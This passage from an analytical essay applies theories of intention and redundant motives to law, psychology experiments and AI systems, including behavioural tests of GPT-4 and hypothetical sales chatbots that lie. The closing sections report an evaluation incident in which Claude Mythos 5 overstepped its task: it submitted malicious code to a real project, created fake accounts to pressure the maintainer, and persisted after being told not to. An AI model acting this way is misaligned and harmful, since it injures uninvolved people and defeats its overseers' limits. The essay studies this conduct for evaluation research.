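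But the bombers' utilities, as given, imply that they would take the step. The raid is over, so its disutility can no longer be avoided, and killing the civilians would now raise the value of their position by 99. If they refuse, they must have an objection to killing civilians as a separate act that they don't have to killing them in the raid. The model can't represent this difference unless it includes that objection.

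Refusing an extra step may not be enough to rule out intention either. In a case that Liao uses against an earlier version of Kamm's argument, a guest's mortal enemy asks for a tray of nuts, unaware that it contains a kind to which he is deathly allergic. The guest passes the tray, intending to kill him, but would not try anything else if the enemy decided not to eat. The extra-step test also doesn't rule out intention for the bomber who is mildly glad of civilian deaths. That bomber would kill the civilians after the raid if doing so had no downside, because their deaths are worth 1 to the bomber.

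### Redundant motives in American courts

American employment law has used both kinds of test. Bavli (2020) attributes the difficulty of mixed-motive cases to their having several sufficient causes. Katz (2018), in *A Rosetta Stone for Causation*, complains that writers on the subject seem to use different languages for its causal concepts. But the main rules correspond fairly directly to the removal test and something like the some-reason test.

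In *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), a school board declined to rehire a teacher, partly because he had phoned a radio station about a new dress code and partly because he had made obscene gestures at pupils. The Constitution protected only the call. The Supreme Court held that the teacher first had to show that his protected speech was a motivating factor. The board could then avoid liability by proving that it would have made the same decision without it. This is the removal test, with the burden of proof on the employer.

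The Court used a similar rule for sex discrimination in *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989). Ann Hopkins had failed to become a partner in an accounting firm. Some partners complained about her manner with staff, and others thought she wasn't feminine enough. The plurality recognised the problem of overdetermination, arguing that if two forces push an object and either would have moved it alone, it can't be true that neither caused the movement. But it allowed the employer to escape liability by proving that it would have made the same decision without the bad motive.

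Congress changed this in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. An employee now wins by showing that race, colour, religion, sex or national origin was a motivating factor in the decision, even if other factors also motivated it. If the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, a court can still declare that it broke the law and award legal fees, but can't award damages or order it to hire or promote the employee. Doreen, who would have blocked the promotion either for the employee's brusqueness alone or for her sex alone, would have escaped liability under *Price Waterhouse* but is liable under the 1991 rule.

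The Act thus uses a weak test to decide whether the employer did wrong and the removal test to decide what the employee can recover. This division is sensible because an employee who would have been passed over anyway has suffered the prejudice but has not lost a job because of it. The motivating-factor rule is stricter than the some-reason test in one respect, since it requires the motive to have played a part in the decision, so an employer who is merely pleased to discover that the person dismissed was a woman has not broken the rule.

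In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Court held that an employer who fires someone for being gay or transgender does so because of sex. It relied on the but-for test and stressed that an event can have several but-for causes. A collision may happen because one driver ran a red light and because the other failed to signal. But each of these causes is necessary, as Alice's benefits are when they are worth 1.2 each, so the argument does not cover a motive that was unnecessary for the firing. An employee still needs the 1991 rule in that case.

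Employees suing under other statutes may have no such rule. Sperino (2023) argues in *The Causation Canon* that the Court now assumes any causal language in a statute requires a but-for cause. Sperino finds that this assumption first appeared in 2013 and was not certain until 2020. Where it applies, an employer is not liable for a redundant motive, however strong.

### What people say about redundant motives

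The Court has defended its reading as the ordinary meaning of phrases such as "because of". Macleod (2019), in *Ordinary Causation*, tested this claim by asking a nationally representative sample of nearly 1,500 jury-eligible people to apply the disputed phrases to cases. Their answers contradicted the Court's claim and were closer to some of the standards it has rejected.

These results count against the removal test as an account of ordinary judgment, because the test applies the but-for standard to motives. They don't help us choose between minimal sets and the weaker tests, because neither requires a motive to be necessary.

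Harold Kelley's *discounting principle* seems to describe the opposite tendency. People give less weight to one possible cause of someone's behaviour when they know of another plausible cause. If we learn that a donor received a large tax deduction, for example, we may doubt that she cared much about the charity. But this is an inference about which motives she had, and we already know from Louis's story that he wants both deaths. Discounting therefore gives us no reason to deny that he intends each of them. It could still distort an experiment if participants don't fully believe what they are told about the agent's motives.

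In *A simple definition of ‘intentionally’*, Quillien and German (2021) propose that people call an outcome intentional to the extent that it happened because of the agent's attitude towards it. In their first study, 195 participants read 19 sentences about a woman called Anne doing things such as sweating or stealing peaches. Half of them rated how intentional each thing was, and the others rated how far it depended on whether Anne wanted it. The two groups' average ratings for each sentence had a correlation of 0.96.

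Another of their studies is closer to a case of redundant motives. Two committee members, A and B, both vote to fund a professor's new computers. A almost always votes yes and B almost always votes no. Some participants read that the request needed both votes, and others read that one vote was enough. They then rated, from 1 to 7, whether each member had intentionally given the professor the computers.

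| Votes needed | A, who usually votes yes | B, who usually votes no |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 5.22 | 5.67 |
| Either | 5.39 | 4.83 |

When either vote alone was enough, the professor would still have got the computers without A's vote or without B's. Participants still tended to agree that each had given them intentionally, though they agreed less about B. Quillien and German found a similar difference in a story about two office workers whose brain implants control the air conditioning, which comes on if either worker wants the room cooler. The average rating for cooling the room intentionally was 4.90 for the worker who is usually sensitive to heat and 3.55 for the one who usually doesn't care.

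So people's answers depend on how unusual each cause is, and they don't simply deny intention when an outcome has a spare cause. None of the definitions discussed so far uses this information, except where it changes what the agent expects. However, these stories have two agents with one motive each, and people may judge one agent with two motives differently.

Using the word "intentionally" to test definitions of intention is also a problem. Quillien and German repeated an experiment by Joshua Knobe in which the chairman of a company approves a profitable programme and says that he doesn't care at all about its effect on the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, participants gave an average of 7.26 on a scale from 1 to 9 for whether he intentionally harmed it. When the programme helped the environment instead, the average for whether he intentionally helped it was 3.06.

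The chairman gives no weight to the environment in either story, so every test discussed here implies that he intends neither effect. Markoč thinks participants shift between two senses of "intentional", one meaning that the agent acted knowingly and the other that the agent aimed at the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* instead concludes that we are more likely to say someone brought about a result intentionally when we disapprove of it.

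On either explanation, the glad bomber would be a poor case to use in an experiment. Participants might well say that the bomber killed the civilians intentionally, but they might say the same of a bomber who didn't care about them, so a high rating would not support the weaker tests. Comparing ratings of the two bombers would help a little, but participants might rate the glad one higher only because they disapprove of that bomber more.

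Alice's pen would be a better test case, because nobody minds whether she gets one. Participants could read what each benefit is worth to her and say whether getting the pen was part of her purpose in donating. One group would read that her tax deduction was worth slightly less than the donation cost her, and another that it was worth slightly more. The minimal-set test predicts that the two groups will answer differently, while the weaker tests predict that they won't. So small a change in the deduction probably wouldn't alter many people's view of the pen.

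## Finding redundant reasons by observing behaviour

The calculations so far start from an agent's beliefs and utilities. We usually know neither for an AI system, but we can rerun it under changed conditions. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second definition of intention, based only on a system's behaviour.

### A definition without utilities

Their Definition 13 uses a *policy oracle*, a function Γ that takes a causal model, with or without interventions, and returns the policy the system would follow in it. Let M be the situation as it is and π = Γ(M) the system's actual policy. The system *behaviourally intends* an outcome in a setting if the outcome belongs to a minimal set Y, guaranteed in minimal sets of settings W that include this one, such that

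Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M, with Y as under π in the settings W).

In other words, guaranteeing all the outcomes in Y makes the system behave differently, and guaranteeing only some of them does not. The definition covers almost anything that adapts. For example, a thermostat that turns off the heating once the room is warm behaviourally intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept this breadth, but think the definition is more appropriate the better we can model the system as a rational agent.

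The definition agrees with Definition 6, which uses beliefs and utilities, under two assumptions (Theorem 14). The first is that the system is *robustly optimal*, meaning it maximises expected utility under every intervention. The second is that it follows π only if π is strictly better than the alternative, so it gives up the act when indifferent.

The proof uses the fact that a guarantee fixes outcomes at the values they take under π, so it doesn't change the value of π. If an optimal system abandons π under the guarantee, the alternative must have become at least as good. If the guarantee makes the alternative better, an optimal system switches to it. The second assumption covers ties. Suppose Louis runs no risk of jail and both deaths are guaranteed, so planting the bomb and staying at home are each worth 100. If he still planted the bomb when indifferent, no guarantee would change his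 behaviour, and he would behaviourally intend neither death.

The two definitions can also disagree when there are several alternatives. By Definition 13, Daniel intends to support only the schools, because guaranteeing them is enough to make him switch to programme 2. Under Definition 6, if we compare programme 1 with one alternative at a time, he also intends to support the clinics. To infer this from his behaviour, an observer would have to remove programme 2.

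### CoinRun and GPT-4

In 2024, Ward and colleagues applied Definition 13 to two CoinRun players. One was the player that ignores a coin right in front of it. The other, trained with coins in many places, does not head for the end of the level when the coin is in front of it. They conclude that the second player intended to get the coin and the first did not.

Strictly speaking, neither player's policy had to change. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* explains that a reinforcement-learning system's policy is fixed once training ends, and that the system then looks up an act for each state it observes. These tests therefore compare behaviour, and a guarantee can affect behaviour only if the system can detect it. If we credited the second player with a coin without changing the screen, it would run to the visible coin as before.

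The other system was GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, and the guarantee was a sentence in the prompt. When a user who may be having a heart attack asks whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 tells them to call for emergency help and not try to self-treat. If the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to seek medical attention.

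In another test, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already suggested a banana, it simply agreed, but if the user suggested an apple, it kept hinting. When GPT-4 was also told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the user towards "monkey" first and moved on to "banana" once the user had said "monkey".

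The apple is not a guarantee in the sense of Definition 13, because GPT-4's original reply would not have made the user say "apple". It is still a useful control, because it shows that mentioning a fruit is not enough to make GPT-4 stop hinting. GPT-4's reply about the apple was also worded differently from its original reply, but Ward and colleagues count a policy as changed only if the meaning changes.

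Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, give a reason to look at the meaning of a model's choice. In their text-adventure example, a model chooses option 2, which is to hide from a bear. In another scene, option 2 is to face a lion. A method that works with the literal output would predict option 2 again. Their method classifies the first choice as cautious and predicts a cautious choice in the new scene. In tests on a choice-based game and two writing tasks, it kept the meaning of the model's acts more consistent than a method based on individual tokens.

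The result depends on the categories, which Pona and colleagues warn can be too coarse or too fine. Suppose a guarantee makes a sales chatbot stop lying about a product's battery life and lie about its price instead. The chatbot's policy has changed if we classify lies by subject, but not if we ask only whether it makes a false claim.

### A chatbot with two sufficient reasons

All these demonstrations guarantee one outcome at a time because Ward and colleagues consider it infeasible to check every minimal set. As with the first CoinRun player, if guaranteeing an outcome doesn't change the behaviour, this shows only that the outcome was not needed.

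In the earlier example, a chatbot's false claim leads a customer to buy a product and take out a subscription. Suppose each sale is worth 5 to the chatbot, making a false claim subtracts 2, and an honest answer would bring neither sale. The false claim is worth 8. An honest answer is worth 0 with nothing guaranteed, 5 with one sale guaranteed and 10 with both. The chatbot therefore answers honestly only if both sales are guaranteed. A tester who guaranteed only the purchase in one test and only the subscription in another would wrongly conclude that the chatbot intended neither.

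The table compares this chatbot with three others. For the second, a false claim subtracts 7 instead of 2, so one sale is not enough. The third gets nothing from the subscription. The fourth makes false claims out of habit, regardless of the outcome.

| Guaranteed | Either sale is enough | Both sales are needed | Only the purchase matters | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | False claim | False claim | False claim | False claim |
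| The purchase | False claim | Honest | Honest | False claim |
| The subscription | False claim | Honest | False claim | False claim |
| Both | Honest | Honest | Honest | False claim |

Only the last test distinguishes the chatbot with two sufficient reasons from the one with a habit. The difference matters to a developer who wants to stop the false claims. The first chatbot would stop making them if the developer removed the rewards for both sales, but not if the developer removed only one. The second would continue in either case because it makes the claims out of habit.

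### Searching through many outcomes

We can guarantee n outcomes in 2ⁿ combinations, but finding one minimal set of guarantees that stops the agent from acting takes only about n + 1 tests. We first guarantee every outcome. If the agent still acts, its reasons are not on our list. If it stops, we release the outcomes one at a time, restoring a guarantee only if the agent acts again without it.

Here is the search for Alice when her three benefits are worth 2 each and the donation costs 3, so that donating is worth 3 to her:

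| Guaranteed without donating | Value of keeping the money | Alice's choice | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three benefits and the newsletter | 6 | Keeps it | Release the newsletter |
| All three benefits | 6 | Keeps it | Release the tax deduction |
| Friends' good opinion and helping people | 4 | Keeps it | Release friends' good opinion |
| Helping people | 2 | Donates | Restore friends' good opinion, release helping people |
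| Friends' good opinion | 2 | Donates | Restore helping people |

Five of the sixteen possible tests show that her friends' good opinion and helping people form a minimal set. This method works if guaranteeing more outcomes never restores the motive. Each outcome in the final set was needed when we tested it, and we were then guaranteeing at least as much as at the end, so it must still be needed at the end.

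Unwelcome outcomes can make this condition fail. Suppose Bob values the insurance money at 10, a cleared plot at 5 and the loss of the garage at −6, so burning it is worth 9. If the money were guaranteed, he would leave the garage alone, because that would be worth 10. But if the loss of the garage were also guaranteed, perhaps because a flood was about to ruin it, leaving it alone would be worth only 4, so he would burn it to clear the plot. We should therefore leave unwelcome outcomes off the list and count them against the action instead.

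The search also finds only one minimal set, and in Alice's case it missed the tax deduction, which she intends as well. To check a particular outcome, we can release it last. If benefits add up, the search then misses an intended outcome only if it is worth less than every outcome that stays guaranteed. The outcomes released before it are not enough to motivate the act, but adding any outcome that stays guaranteed would make them enough. Adding the outcome we are checking would do the same if it is worth at least as much as one of those. So the search may miss Alice's free pen, but not a tax deduction worth as much as her other benefits.

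Repeating the search once for each of n outcomes, with that outcome last, takes at most n² + 1 tests, since the first test is the same every time. For thirty outcomes, that is at most 901 tests, while testing every combination would take more than a billion. But a language model's answers can vary between runs, so each test may need many runs.

### Predicting the effect of a guarantee

Predicting the effect of a guarantee from ordinary behaviour would be easier still, but Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that this can be impossible, even if the system is optimal and knows exactly what its acts do in ordinary conditions.

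In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and a patient's health also depends on blood pressure. The AI might be using either of two causal models, which make identical predictions for ordinary patients. The table shows the chance of good health under each model, calculated from its equations. In the last two rows, a second drug fixes the patient's blood pressure.

| Patients | First treatment | Second treatment |
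|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, either model | 40% | 60% |
| Blood pressure fixed, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Blood pressure fixed, second model | 80% | 40% |

For ordinary patients, the system chooses the second treatment whichever model it uses, so we can't tell from those choices what it would do for patients on the second drug. Fixing blood pressure and guaranteeing a sale are both interventions, so watching a chatbot with ordinary customers may not reveal how it would behave if the purchase were certain.

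Bellot and colleagues prove that observers can sometimes rule out a decision a system might make in a new environment, and that testing the system in more environments narrows the possibilities. But if the system's goal differs from the one observers measure, and they don't know how the two are related, they can't predict its choice at all. Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour can't show whether a system believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a person would have done equally well as a member of another group.

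These results favour running the interventions, as Definition 13 requires. They also show that the shorter search skips most combinations by assuming that guaranteeing more never restores the motive. The tests we do run may not confirm this assumption.

### Joint reasons and reserve reasons

Even by testing every combination, we can't determine whether an agent acted for two sufficient reasons at once or acted for one and would have turned to the other only without the first. Suppose another chatbot makes the false claim only to sell the product, and considers the subscription only when the purchase is already certain. It makes the claim when neither sale or only one is guaranteed, and answers honestly when both are. The chatbot that acts for both sales at once behaves the same way. When Theorem 14 applies, we reach the same conclusions from behaviour as from utilities, and utilities don't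 show which reason the agent acted on.

Evidence about how the system reached its decision might help identify redundant reasons. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a model moving through a grid to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its written reasoning at many points and made it choose a move immediately. In the median case, its preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the reasoning also stated a commitment to a move, and in nearly all of these the preference had settled before the statement.

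If a chatbot's preference for the false claim settled before its reasoning first mentioned the subscription, this would suggest that the subscription came too late to determine the preference, as when Mary remembers her university application after deciding to volunteer. But the subscription might have influenced the chatbot before the text mentioned it because, as Okcu and colleagues note, written reasoning need not reflect the computation that produces the answer.

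### Prompts that change more than the outcome

A sentence meant to guarantee an outcome may also change a system's beliefs or goals. In an example from Ward and colleagues, GPT-4 translated a user's French instructions for making something dangerous, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, Definition 13 implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make it.

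Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions would produce until the added sentence named it, in which case GPT-4 did not intend to teach the user how to make it. Or GPT-4 may have recognised this from the start, and the sentence shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm, in which case the intention may have been real. The ambulance example has a similar weakness, because a user who has called an ambulance may also seem more likely to be having a real heart attack.

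The UK AI Security Institute faced a similar problem when it investigated an incident from July 2026. It had asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. The model called its targets "personas", which raised the question of whether it attacked them because it thought they were simulated.

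In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resumed the task from just before the attack, using a simulator with no internet access. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, inserting up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the evaluation. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

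These edits target a belief and do not guarantee an outcome, but the reasoning is similar. If they changed the belief, Mythos 5 did not need to think the maintainer was simulated in order to attack. Combining many edits tests this well, because a single edit could leave the model with other grounds for the same belief. However, its answers to direct questions may not show what it believed while carrying out the task. In many experiments it still stated, for poor reasons, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file for AI coding assistants, but a human developer's project might also contain one.

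A guarantee test would instead tell Mythos 5 that it already had the protected data. If it then stopped attacking, that would suggest it attacked to get the data. If it continued, the attack didn't depend on getting the data, and we could then guarantee the data together with other things it might be trying to achieve.

Either result could mislead. A model may stop because the added information makes it suspect it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, behaved better than earlier ones. A control like the apple would help, such as an equally surprising sentence that leaves the outcome open.

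A model may also carry on because it fails to use what it has been told. In three of the failures that Okcu and colleagues describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and moved towards the wall anyway. The first assumption of Theorem 14 excludes such mistakes, but a tester can't be sure they are absent. The tester can partly check for them by guaranteeing all the outcomes together. If the chatbot becomes honest when both sales are guaranteed, it can evidently respond to this kind of information. If it still makes false claims when only one sale is guaranteed, it is then more likely to be making them to get the other sale.
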